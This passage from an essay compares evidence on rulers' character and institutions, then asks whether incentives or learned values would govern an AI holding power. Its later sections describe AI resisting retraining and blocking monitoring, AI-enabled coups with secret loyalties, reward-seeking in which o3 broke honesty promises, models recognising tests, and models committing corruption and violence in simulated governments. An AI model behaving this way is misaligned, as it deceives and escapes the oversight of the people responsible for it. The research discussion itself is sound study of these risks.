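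Growth rose after some rulers' deaths and fell after others, and the average change was almost zero. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4 percent a year. The lack of a general improvement is a problem for a purely institutional account. Melnick and colleagues found that rulers provide fewer benefits the longer they stay, which they attributed to incentives. If incentives alone explained how rulers behave, replacing an established ruler with a newcomer should usually have raised growth.

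The effect came from autocracies. Among 29 leaders whose countries had a Polity score of zero or below, J was 1.621, which implies an effect of 2.1 points a year. Among 22 leaders of more democratic countries, J was 1.000. The effect was strongest in autocracies without political parties, though only nine leaders died in such countries. Jones and Olken could not detect it in autocracies with parties. They also found no effect in the poorest countries, perhaps because a ruler can do little with a very weak state.

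Institutions sometimes change after a ruler dies. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975, and Machel's successor moved Mozambique towards multiparty elections. Some of the effect on growth may therefore have come through new rules. But if the rules could change only after a particular ruler died, he was probably part of the reason they had lasted.

### Shuffling the leaders' terms

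A sudden death can also disrupt a government for a while, whoever takes over. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) worried that Jones and Olken might have mistaken some of this disruption for differences between leaders. Berry and Fowler also wanted to use more than 57 changes of leader, so they developed a test that includes every leader and every year.

Suppose a country grows by 4, 4 and 1 percent in three successive years. Leader A governs for the first two years and leader B for the third. If we predict each year's growth from the average under that year's leader, the predictions are perfect, and the leaders appear to explain 100 percent of the variation. If we shuffle the terms so that B governs first and A governs for the last two years, A's average becomes 2.5 percent, and the leaders explain only 25 percent of the variation. If leaders made no difference, the two orders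 would be equally likely to fit better.

Berry and Fowler tested whether leaders affect growth, using data for the whole world between 1876 and 2010. They shuffled the order of leaders within each country 1,000 times, keeping each leader's years together. Growth that drifts for other reasons will make leaders look important in the shuffled data too, so leaders' influence shows only in how much better they explain growth in the real data.

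| Countries | Number | Variation explained by real terms | Average for shuffled terms | Shuffles that fit better than the real terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 153 | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Always autocratic | 29 | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Changed between autocracy and democracy | 89 | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| Always democratic | 35 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |

Leaders clearly mattered in the world as a whole and in countries that changed regime. The result for lasting autocracies was borderline, and lasting democracies showed no sign of an effect.

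The size of the effect is less certain. Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds 1.5 points a year, almost exactly what Jones and Olken found. These two estimates are inconsistent. The standard deviation of growth in their data is 6 points, so if leaders accounted for 24 percent of the variance, a leader one standard deviation above average would add 6 × √0.24, or about 2.9 points. An effect of 1.5 points corresponds to about 6 percent of the variance. The comparison with shuffled terms does not depend on either estimate.

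This method loses the main advantage of studying deaths, because most of these leaders left office for political reasons. If voters or generals removed leaders after bad years, the test could suggest that leaders mattered when they did not. Berry and Fowler found only a weak link between growth and losing office, and in simulations with a link of that strength, the test produced false positives at about the expected rate.

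Democratic leaders may also influence outcomes other than growth. When Berry and Fowler applied the test to American governors, they found no effect on income or employment but did find effects on state revenue, federal aid and property crime. Controlling for the governor's party barely changed these results. Governors of the same party in the same state therefore seem to have governed differently, even though their choices had no detectable effect on the state's economy.

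### Which leaders made the difference?

Knowing that leaders matter in general doesn't help much in judging a particular one. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much each of 646 leaders who governed for at least three years between 1951 and 2014 contributed to growth. They compared growth under each leader with growth in the same region at the same time and with growth under the country's other leaders. They then shrank each estimate towards zero, and shrank it more when the country's growth was erratic or the leader's term was short.

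Only 44 leaders had an effect on economic growth that was distinguishable from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the highest estimated effect, but Deng Xiaoping's was not significant, partly because China also grew quickly under other leaders. Democratic leaders made up 36 percent of the 44, compared with 27 percent of the whole sample, so autocrats were not overrepresented.

This is compatible with the other two studies because they pool many leaders. If someone tosses 100 coins 20 times each and some are biased, the number of heads may vary more from coin to coin than it would if all the coins were fair, yet it can still be impossible to tell which are biased.

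Noise explains why autocrats do not stand out individually. Easterly and Pennings estimate that leader quality has a standard deviation of 1.35 points in autocracies (including countries that changed regime) and 1.04 in established democracies. But unexplained yearly swings in growth are almost twice as large in autocracies, at 5.0 points against 2.6. Suppose a leader governs for *T* years, *q* is the standard deviation of leader quality and *n* is that of the yearly swings. Leaving aside lasting differences between countries, the share of the variation in leaders' average growth that reflects the leaders themselves is

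q²/(q² + n²/T)

For a six-year term, this is about 30 percent in autocracies and 49 percent in established democracies. An autocrat may affect growth more than a democratic leader does and still be harder to judge from the growth record.

The studies disagree about democracies, however. Putting the estimates for established democracies into the formula for J gives about 1.8, while Jones and Olken found 1.0. Some of this gap could be chance, since Jones and Olken had only 22 deaths to study. The studies also define democracy differently. Jones and Olken counted any country with a Polity score above zero, while Easterly and Pennings required an average above 7.5, which leaves out many countries with erratic growth. The gap in leader quality between autocracies and democracies was also not statistically significant. So the evidence that leaders matter in autocracies is fairly good, but the evidence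 that they matter more there than in democracies is weaker than Jones and Olken's results suggest.

None of these tests shows whether autocrats tend to help or harm. Rizio and Skali (2020, *The Leadership Quarterly*) looked for autocrats with unusually high or low growth in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* By chance, about 2.5 percent of autocrats should fall in each group. They found that 6.8 percent had unusually low growth, which is reliably more than chance, and 3.3 percent had unusually high growth, which is not reliably more than chance.

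Rizio and Skali's main test attributes all growth during a leader's time in power to that leader, so a ruler who took over a stagnating country could count as harmful. They therefore checked whether growth changed when these autocrats took power. It fell when the harmful ones arrived but did not reliably rise when the apparently successful ones did, which suggests that the successful ones inherited economies that were already growing. The fall is less convincing because the harmful rulers were selected for poor growth, so growth was likely to have been better before them. The same bias should have produced a rise under the successful rulers, so the lack of a reliable rise is more striking, although there were probably only about 20 of these rulers.

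### Monarchs who inherited their power

Leaders of democracies might have similar effects on growth because institutions restrain them, or because elections keep out the worst candidates. Berry and Fowler favour neither explanation. Hereditary monarchies help to distinguish the two explanations because monarchs took the throne by birth, regardless of ability. A parliament could limit what a king did but usually had no part in choosing him.

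*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studies 339 monarchs of 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. It starts from ratings of the monarchs' mental ability by the early 20th-century historian Frederick Adams Woods. One objection to these ratings is that a historian may think a king was clever because his country did well.

To get around this, Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding. European dynasties married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this could harm their children. Carlos II of Spain had an inbreeding coefficient of about 25 percent, as high as that of a child of two siblings. Half of this came from his parents being uncle and niece, and half from marriages between relatives in earlier generations. More inbred monarchs had lower ability ratings, so the researchers could estimate the effect of ability using only the differences in ability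 that inbreeding predicted.

A monarch one standard deviation more able gained about 16 percent more territory and raised the urban population under his or her rule by about 14 percent. Able monarchs tended to improve finances, commerce and public order. They took part in fewer international wars but won a larger share of their battles. Woods expected marriage within successful dynasties to produce better rulers, so his prejudices should have hidden the harm from inbreeding.

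These estimates assume that inbreeding affected the state only through the ruler. But a dynasty in trouble might, for example, have arranged a marriage between cousins to secure an alliance, then lost territory because of that same trouble. Ottinger and Voigtländer obtained similar results using only the inbreeding that came from earlier generations, which makes this explanation less likely.

Where a parliament or similar body placed substantial limits on monarchs, their ability made almost no difference to borders or urban population. Selection cannot easily explain this, because these monarchs also inherited their thrones. This is some of the best evidence that constraints reduce a ruler's influence. But countries did not get parliaments at random. A state with rich merchants and a capable civil service might have been both more likely to have a strong parliament and better able to survive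 a foolish king.

In *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, Smith and Gray (2021) applied the shuffling test to European monarchs and ministers and found no substantial effect on economic growth. Ottinger and Voigtländer, however, found that rulers' ability affected growth in six states. Smith and Gray also found that Roman emperors affected the empire's borders, especially in defence. These findings might be reconciled if rulers before 1800 had more control over armies than over the economy.

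### Why might dictators get worse?

All these studies compare one ruler with another, whereas Acton's claim is about what happens to a single ruler over time. In *The dictator effect* (2014), Papaioannou and van Zanden argue that dictators find it harder to carry out sound economic policies the longer they stay in office. They suggest this happens because people stop telling a dictator the truth and because winning changes the dictator's personality. A post on Utrecht University's Economic and Social History Blog applies the idea to Vladimir Putin and attributes Russia's stagnation to "the gradual corruption of uncontrolled power".

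If long rule made leaders worse, growth should improve most after the deaths of those who had governed longest. Jones and Olken found, however, that time in office did not predict the change in growth. This is weak evidence against the idea that long rule makes leaders worse, because they had few deaths to study and a country may need more than five years to recover from a long dictatorship.

Gilli and Li (2019), in *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*, accept that many dictators get worse but explain it without any change in character. They give the examples of the Shah of Iran, Robert Mugabe and Hosni Mubarak, who each began with popular reforms and ended with repression and corruption. (One of their figures is misleading. They cite the fall in Zimbabwe's life expectancy from 59 to 37 years, but AIDS caused much of it.)

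In Gilli and Li's model, some dictators want good policies and others prefer to enrich themselves or pursue an ideology. Gilli and Li use "selectorate" to mean the dictator's key backers, a group closer to the winning coalition. When the backers do not know which kind of dictator they have, a bad one may choose good policies to look like a good one, much as a corrupt Brazilian mayor might behave honestly before an election. Once they know, a bad dictator gains nothing by pretending, because backers who are strong enough will remove the dictator whatever the policy, and weak ones will keep the dictator anyway.

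The backers' choice depends on what they would lose in a coup. Let X be the total patronage, φ the effective size of the group and Δ the value of good policy, and let π be the chance that a new dictator is good. A known bad dictator gives each backer X/φ. After a coup, each has a chance φ of keeping a place worth X/φ, plus a chance π of getting good policy. A coup is therefore worthwhile if

X + πΔ > X/φ

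If X and Δ are equal and half of all possible dictators are good, φ, the backers' chance of keeping their places, must be more than two-thirds. In the earlier example of an autocracy with rigged elections, that chance was only 1 percent.

In the model, better information makes policy worse only when the backers are strong, and strong backers then remove the bad dictator. Weak backers would have tolerated bad policy even without the information, unless they feared a popular revolt. This seriously limits what the model can explain. It can explain a dictator who gets worse and soon falls to a coup, but it explains Mugabe less well, since he stayed in office for almost two decades after Zimbabwe's economy began to collapse. The model also has only two periods, so it compares informed backers with uninformed ones and does not show backers learning over the years.

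Several kinds of evidence could help to separate this account from the view that power corrupts:

- **New backers.** A ruler who replaces the old coalition with people who do not know him well has a new chance to build a reputation. Gilli and Li's account implies that his conduct could improve, while a ruler whom power had corrupted would probably carry on as before.
- **A move to a new post.** Chinese city leaders regularly move between cities. If an official with a long record of misrule behaves well at first in a city where nobody knows him, reputation is the better explanation.
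- **Rulers who began with good motives.** In Gilli and Li's model these rulers do not get worse. If power corrupts, at least some of them should.

The first two comparisons would need care, because new backers and new posts also bring new incentives. For example, a ruler who has just purged his coalition may behave well because he is nervous.

*The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?* (Nyrup 2020) comes closest to following the same ruler as his power changes. Using data on cabinet members, Nyrup finds that the economy does better under a given dictator when the ruling elite or civil society can constrain him, and worse as he becomes more powerful. Fixed character alone is hard to square with this result, which fits the incentive claim, the revelation claim and the view that power changes people. Rulers who lost power late in their careers but stayed in office would be the most useful cases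 for telling these three explanations apart by timing. Even then, bad economic results may sometimes cause the loss of constraint, because a recession could lead a dictator to purge his ministers.

### Does character matter most where constraints are weakest?

Selectorate theory and the psychological view are easier to reconcile than their defenders sometimes suggest. A ruler who depends on a small coalition has more discretion, so his character should matter more. The results for autocrats without parties and for monarchs without parliaments fit this prediction well. So does the finding by Horowitz and colleagues that a leader's background affects the risk of war mainly in autocracies.

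But these results show more directly that constraints matter than that coalition size does. Two autocrats may depend on equally few people, yet one may face a party or legislature that can refuse him. None of these researchers counted supporters. A change after a ruler's death also doesn't have to come from a difference in character, because a successor may bring different allies or face different foreign governments. Raoul Cédras of Haiti has the worst estimate in Easterly and Pennings, largely because other countries imposed sanctions after his coup.

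Most of these studies also measure growth, which is a poor guide to how cruel or corrupt a ruler is. Georgios Papadopoulos of Greece, Emílio Médici of Brazil and Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea are among the ten leaders with the best growth estimates in Easterly and Pennings, and their governments all tortured opponents. Jones and Olken looked for changes in armed conflict after leaders died and found none, but wars are rare enough that they could easily have missed an effect. They did not test for torture or theft. Researchers could use the same deaths to test whether Political Terror Scale scores change, although the scale does not go back far enough to cover all of them.

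The evidence on monarchs has a similar gap, because Ottinger and Voigtländer's results are mainly about intelligence. An able king who conquered his neighbour's cities counts as a success in their data, regardless of what his soldiers did there. Intelligence probably helps a ruler whether he wants to build roads or to find and kill his opponents.

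## Would incentives or learned values govern an AI that holds power?

Intelligence would also make an AI ruler more effective at whatever it was trying to do. Such a ruler might be an AI system that ran a ministry, an army or a whole state and made decisions that people could not easily reverse. Its conduct could depend on its incentive structure, the rewards, penalties, monitoring and rivals it faced in a given situation. It could also depend on its learned values, the dispositions it acquired in training and carried from one situation to another. Saying that an AI "wants" something here means only that it reliably chooses actions that bring it about.

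### The case for incentives

Power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. An AI trying to cure a disease could do more with a larger budget, and could do nothing if someone switched it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this argument, and selectorate theorists defend their assumption that politicians want to stay in power in much the same way. If the argument is right, an AI's exact goals matter less for predicting its conduct than what would happen to it if it tried to take more power.

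In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this reasoning to the law. They expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that humans do not share, unless something changes. Each side would then do best to disempower or destroy the other permanently, although the conflict would harm both. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack 4, open conflict 1, and submitting to an attack 0. Attacking yields 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

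*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A right to be spared needless harm would do little, but economic rights would let humans and AIs make many small deals over a long period. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from such trade would far exceed those from war. In the example, future trade worth 2 to each side would raise the value of peace to 5, more than a surprise attack would bring, without changing the AI's goals.

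Attacking is still the best response to an attack, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Economic rights in this example therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, much as the same rules in Egorov and Sonin's model can lead to either mercy or repeated executions. An AI would also have little reason to value property that a legislature could confiscate the following year. And trade gives it a reason for restraint only while humans can supply something it can't get more cheaply by other means. Humans could be able to do that for the first AIs of this kind but not for later ones.

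### The case for learned values

Selectorate theory assumes that rulers want to stay in office. This is reasonable for people who have fought their way to the top of a government, but developers can influence what an AI wants. Training might produce an AI with no interest in keeping power, or one that readily steps aside when people ask it to. Bostrom's argument doesn't rule this out, because power is of little use to an AI whose goal is to leave humans in charge.

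Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Anthropic attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI conduct to harmful values, limited knowledge, or too little wisdom to turn good values into good actions. It says clear rules are more transparent and make violations easier to spot, but cannot anticipate every situation, so it generally prefers to cultivate values and judgement. It also worries that a model could generalize badly from a narrow rule. For example, a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this was no use to the person asking, might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping people.

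Anthropic is mostly choosing between two kinds of character, not between institutions and character, because a model that has learned to follow a rule has acquired a disposition, and nothing in the rule itself penalises the model for breaking it. Anthropic also wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, in case training has failed to instil the intended values. This precaution resembles Hume's maxim that a system of government should be designed as if every man were a knave. But oversight of a powerful AI may work only if the AI is disposed to accept it.

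Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes controlling an AI's motivations from controlling its options. Limiting its options is the more institutional approach. Motivations matter most in what he calls "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue if it tried. Developers cannot safely test a powerful AI in such situations, so they have to infer how it would behave there from how it behaves in safer ones. The revelation claim implies that this inference could fail badly, because people who behave alike under tight rules may behave very differently under loose ones.

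### Who could remove an AI, and would it resist?

At present a developer can retrain or withdraw a model, a customer can switch to a competitor, and the owner of a data centre can cut the power. These people can remove an AI from a job, but they are not much like a winning coalition, because most of them are not looking for a rival AI that will give them a share of the treasury in return for their support. A developer is more like a parliament that can dismiss a prime minister at any time, except that the developer can also retrain the AI to have different values.

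Part of selectorate theory could still apply. Suppose an AI governs a country and keeps its position only while ten executives approve of its work. In the simplified model from earlier, a ruler with ten essential supporters spends only 9 percent of the total on public goods. An AI that had learned to satisfy those executives might govern similarly, even if it wanted nothing for itself. Obedience to overseers therefore doesn't guarantee good government if there are very few of them. This prediction depends on how many people the AI must please, and hardly at all on whether it resembles a human ruler.

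The rest of the theory assumes that the AI wants to keep its position. An AI that was indifferent to replacement would have no reason to buy off the people who could replace it. Threatening to remove it would not discipline it, so they would have to actually remove or retrain it. An AI that wanted to preserve its current goals might fear retraining more than losing its position. That would give it a reason to behave well while its developer was monitoring it, and perhaps a reason to block the monitoring.

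### Do copies of one model count as a coalition?

An AI ruler could staff the police and the tax office with copies of itself. The copies would not necessarily make up a large coalition, because supporters constrain a ruler only if they might defect.

Suppose a human ruler orders 500 police officers to fire on a crowd, and each officer independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that none of them refuses is 0.99^500, which is less than 1 percent. Now suppose 500 copies of one model replace the officers, and the model has a 1 percent chance of having learned to refuse such orders. The chance that none of the copies refuses is 99 percent, because they all learned the same response and so act as one supporter. Real copies would receive different instructions and information, so their decisions would not match perfectly, but they would probably match much better than those of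 500 people.

Bribery would also work differently among copies of the same model. If every copy wants the same outcome for the world, none of them gains from being in the coalition, so the loyalty norm would not apply. The usual theory might apply if each copy wants to keep itself running, because computing time could then serve as a private good. Researchers would therefore need to know what the copies want before they could determine the coalition's size. Models from competing developers, with different training and weaknesses, would be more like an ordinary coalition.

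### Rulers who need nobody

AI could also free human rulers from needing supporters. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. If AI did most of this work, governments would lose much of their reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. In selectorate theory, oil revenue has a similar effect. This could happen without any AI seeking power, because people could lose influence gradually as governments and companies replaced them with cheaper AI.

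Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a country has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. A leader with enough capable AI systems might not need them. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that insiders build into a model, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI.

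In the simplified model, with the same assumptions as before and a selectorate of 1,000, a ruler must spend 28 percent of revenue to keep ten essential supporters loyal and 25 percent to keep one. A ruler with no essential supporters can spend nothing on loyalty, because nobody's defection would matter. Replacing nine of the ten supporters with machines therefore frees only 3 percent of revenue, and replacing the tenth frees another 25 percent.

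All of the revenue is then discretionary, and the theory predicts very little. A ruler who needs nobody could build hospitals or kill every critic and stay in power either way. This applies equally to an AI and to a human with an obedient machine army. Foreign governments, saboteurs or rival AIs might still impose some limits, but selectorate theory doesn't describe those. Within them, nearly everything would depend on the ruler's values. The theory is more useful before that point, because it implies that rulers will want to automate their supporters' work and that supporters should try to stop them while rulers still need their cooperation.

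Anthropic hopes that a model's values could partly replace the missing supporters. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people to cooperate, and it wants Claude to refuse such cooperation even if Anthropic itself asks. An AI that reliably refused would constrain a human ruler as a principled army officer does, but without expecting a share of the treasury. Its learned values would then be part of the ruler's incentives. Secret loyalties are especially dangerous under this arrangement, since every copy of the AI in an army could have the same one.

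### How training turns incentives into dispositions

An AI's incentives and values are hard to separate because developers use incentives to produce the values. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be absent when people later use the model, but the model keeps the dispositions it learned, much as diplomats in New York kept habits they had formed under other rules.

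*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests what happens when the incentive is to win over an audience. El and Zou used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. Twenty simulated audience members, played by another model, chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model's messages on new material with the original model's, using GPT-4o to detect harmful content. The table shows the results for the second version.

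| Harmful content (percentage of messages) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

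Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The trained models also became more persuasive in most cases. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

The results in *Moloch's Bargain* only partly fit its title, which suggests that the models gave up honesty in return for success. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 40 percent, but its sales pitches won only 50.5 percent of contests against the original model's. Llama's disinformation on social media fell even as its posts became more popular. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The simulated audiences saw only the messages, so they could not check a pitch against the product description. Like Brazilian voters before the audits, they lacked information, and better-informed audiences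 might have trained the models to be more honest.

**Why a trait spreads.** Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where it describes how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form, the change in the share of attempts that show a trait is

Δp = Cov(w, T)/w̄

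where T is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it does not, w is the attempt's success and w̄ is average success. Suppose that 30 percent of a model's attempts flatter the grader, and that these succeed 60 percent of the time while the others succeed 50 percent of the time. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.021, and average success is 0.53. If training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, flattery rises by about 4 percentage points in one round. After ten rounds at the same success rates, it makes up about 73 percent of attempts.

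A trait such as flattery can spread without causing success, merely because it tends to occur in the same attempts as something the grader rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows this with a very simple policy, little more than a table of possible actions. The experiments kept the reward the same and varied only how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. The equation's predictions closely matched how the trait spread. A trait that no action displayed could not spread at all, however strong the incentive. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which a model's starting traits influence what later training does to it. Two models with different starting traits could therefore go through the same training and come out with different values.

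In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They verified it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not its developers would approve.

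An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows why variety could have this effect. Training reinforces a trick for one kind of puzzle only when that puzzle comes up, but any task can reinforce the habit of asking what the grader wants. With enough variety, reward-seeking can take over even if it was rare at first. The result assumes that reward-seeking gives the AI an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter objected that the toy model leaves out the effort reward-seeking takes. If an AI needs the ordinary skill anyway, it may do better to improve that skill than to think about the grader.

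A model that wants to do well and one that wants to please the grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell these motives apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader and users wanted. For example, one set said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones, while the other set reversed these preferences. If each copy follows what it believes the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward. The researchers checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short programs, it identified the right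 target each time.

They then examined OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. As training progressed, the model sided more often with the grader against users and developers across 14 coding tests. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and European law, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model could keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete a task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Believing that the grader rewarded task completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. The late version already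 broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the large change came from persuading it that the grader rewarded honesty.

On this evidence, training can produce an AI whose main learned value is to respond to incentives. Hume's maxim that every man is a knave would be fairly accurate for such a system, and monitoring would work well as long as the AI expected a grader to notice what it did. However, the reinforcement learning in this experiment included no safety training, so the result does not show what released models are like. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The amount or variety of training could explain the difference, but one replication attempt on one model cannot settle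 that.

OpenAI has also used reinforcement learning to train good traits directly, including honesty, concern for human welfare and openness to correction. Its researchers wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait under pressure, then rewarded the model for showing it. The trained model outperformed a model given the same amount of other training on more than 80 percent of over 50 benchmarks. The benefits extended well beyond the original conversations, which is encouraging. But a reward-seeking model could also score well on a benchmark if it predicted what the examiners wanted.

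If a grader rewards only good conduct, a reward-seeking AI has every reason to behave well, so training cannot distinguish it from an AI with good values. Voters in Ferraz and Finan's model face the same problem with corrupt mayors who behave well to win re-election. The difference between the two AIs might appear only once they had enough power that nobody could grade them.

Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs through documents, instead of telling a model what the grader wanted, partly because capable models often recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a trap and sided with the user. When a model governs well in a simulation, researchers likewise have to consider that it may have recognised the test.

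## Experiments that vary the rules and the language model

Researchers can give one language model different rules, or give different models the same rules, and repeat the experiment cheaply. They can't do this with historical rulers, for example by making Leopold II rule the Congo again under a different constitution or by trying ten other kings in his place. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the rules and the choice of model both had large effects. Which effect looks larger depends on the outcome the researchers measured and on which models and rules they compared.

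### Six models in three simulated governments

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had language models play government institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a supreme court. They wrote templates for three stylised governments. The "communist" one concentrates authority in a General Secretary, a Politburo and central planners. The "socialist" one has an elected prime minister, a parliament, a constitutional court and bodies that represent workers. The "federal" one resembles the United States, with a president, Congress, auditors and independent courts.

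The study ran six models in each government, with 8 to 12 runs per combination. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, looked for corruption in 28,112 segments of transcript. A run counts as a "governance failure" if the judge found at least one sufficiently serious abuse of power in it. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed. Qwen 3.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

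| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Qwen 3.5 (0.8) | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 (2) | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 (4) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the model, except for models that fail almost every time under any structure. A sum of squares is a simple way to check this. To measure how much failure rates vary between models, we subtract the overall average from each model's average across the three governments, square the differences, add them up, and multiply by three, because each model's average covers three cells. The same steps for the three governments, multiplied by six instead, measure the variation between governments.

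The calculations below are not in the paper, but are based on applying this method to its published percentages. "Core corruption" covers a narrower list of abuses, such as bribery, theft and favouritism. The last two columns include only GPT-5-mini, Claude and the smallest Qwen, the three models with the lowest failure rates.

| Outcome | Between models (all six) | Between governments (all six) | Between models (three) | Between governments (three) |
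|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance failure | 8,090 | 1,640 | 2,820 | 3,590 |
| Core corruption | 12,700 | 1,090 | 2,120 | 1,370 |
| Severe core corruption | 15,670 | 1,190 | 1,420 | 1,220 |

Across all six models, governance failure varies about five times as much between models as between governments. The ratio is that high partly because there are six models and only three governments. Dividing each sum of squares by its number of independent comparisons (five and two) reduces the ratio to about two. Among the three models furthest from the ceiling, governance failure varies more between governments than between models, as the paper claims, but both narrower measures vary more between models.

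Even that one lead for governments depends on one or two runs. If one of Claude's eight failures in the federal system had been a clean run, the two sums would have been almost equal. If two had been clean, the sum for models would have been larger, at about 3,760 compared with 3,000 for governments. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude's failure rate in that system runs from 44 to 97.5 percent.

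The worst government also differs by model. GPT-5-mini failed most often in the communist system, while Claude failed twice as often in the federal system as in the communist one. Anyone designing institutions for an AI would therefore need to know which model they were designing for. On average, the federal system did no better than the communist one, despite its elections, courts and auditors. The study does not test selectorate theory, though, because S P and Kumaraguru did not vary how many supporters a leader needed to stay in power.

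Differences in training seem to explain the failures better than their suggestion that sufficiently capable models overwhelm weak institutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed least, even though it is far more capable than a Qwen model with four billion parameters.

Their scoring also pushes failure rates towards 100 percent, because one bad segment is enough to fail a run of roughly 150. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of segments at random, about 78 percent of honest runs would count as failures. In a comparison with human readers on 200 segments, 82 percent of the judge's corruption flags were right, and it caught 74 percent of the segments that people considered corrupt. S P and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are slightly too low. That is reasonable for segments but doesn't follow for whole runs, although the extra thresholds for severity and confidence should remove some false alarms.

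### Changing only the rules, or only the model

How much institutions appear to matter in any comparison of this kind depends on how much the chosen rules differ and how much the chosen models differ. Institutions would look decisive if researchers placed similar models in a democracy and a police state, but trivial if they placed a careful model and a reckless one in two similar democracies.

Experiments that vary only the rules or only the language model can show that the factor they vary matters, but not that it matters more than the other. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing rules such as those on communication and the order of moves changed what groups of agents achieved, even with the same agents, preferences and payoffs. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) kept the rules the same and changed only the model. It put ten agents in a simulated town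 for 15 days, with written laws against theft, violence and arson. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no crimes and all survived. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents were all dead within four days, after widespread violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents also all died, with little violence, after failing to organise themselves.

These differences are striking, but Akkil and colleagues work for the company that built the town. They give detailed figures for one run of each world, though they report that repeat runs went much the same way. Nothing enforced the town's laws, so the comparison shows how models differ when constraints are weak. For *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with Grok agents. They found that software they had helped design could block crimes, but that punishing agents did not change their later conduct.

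### The same models as citizens, bosses and kings

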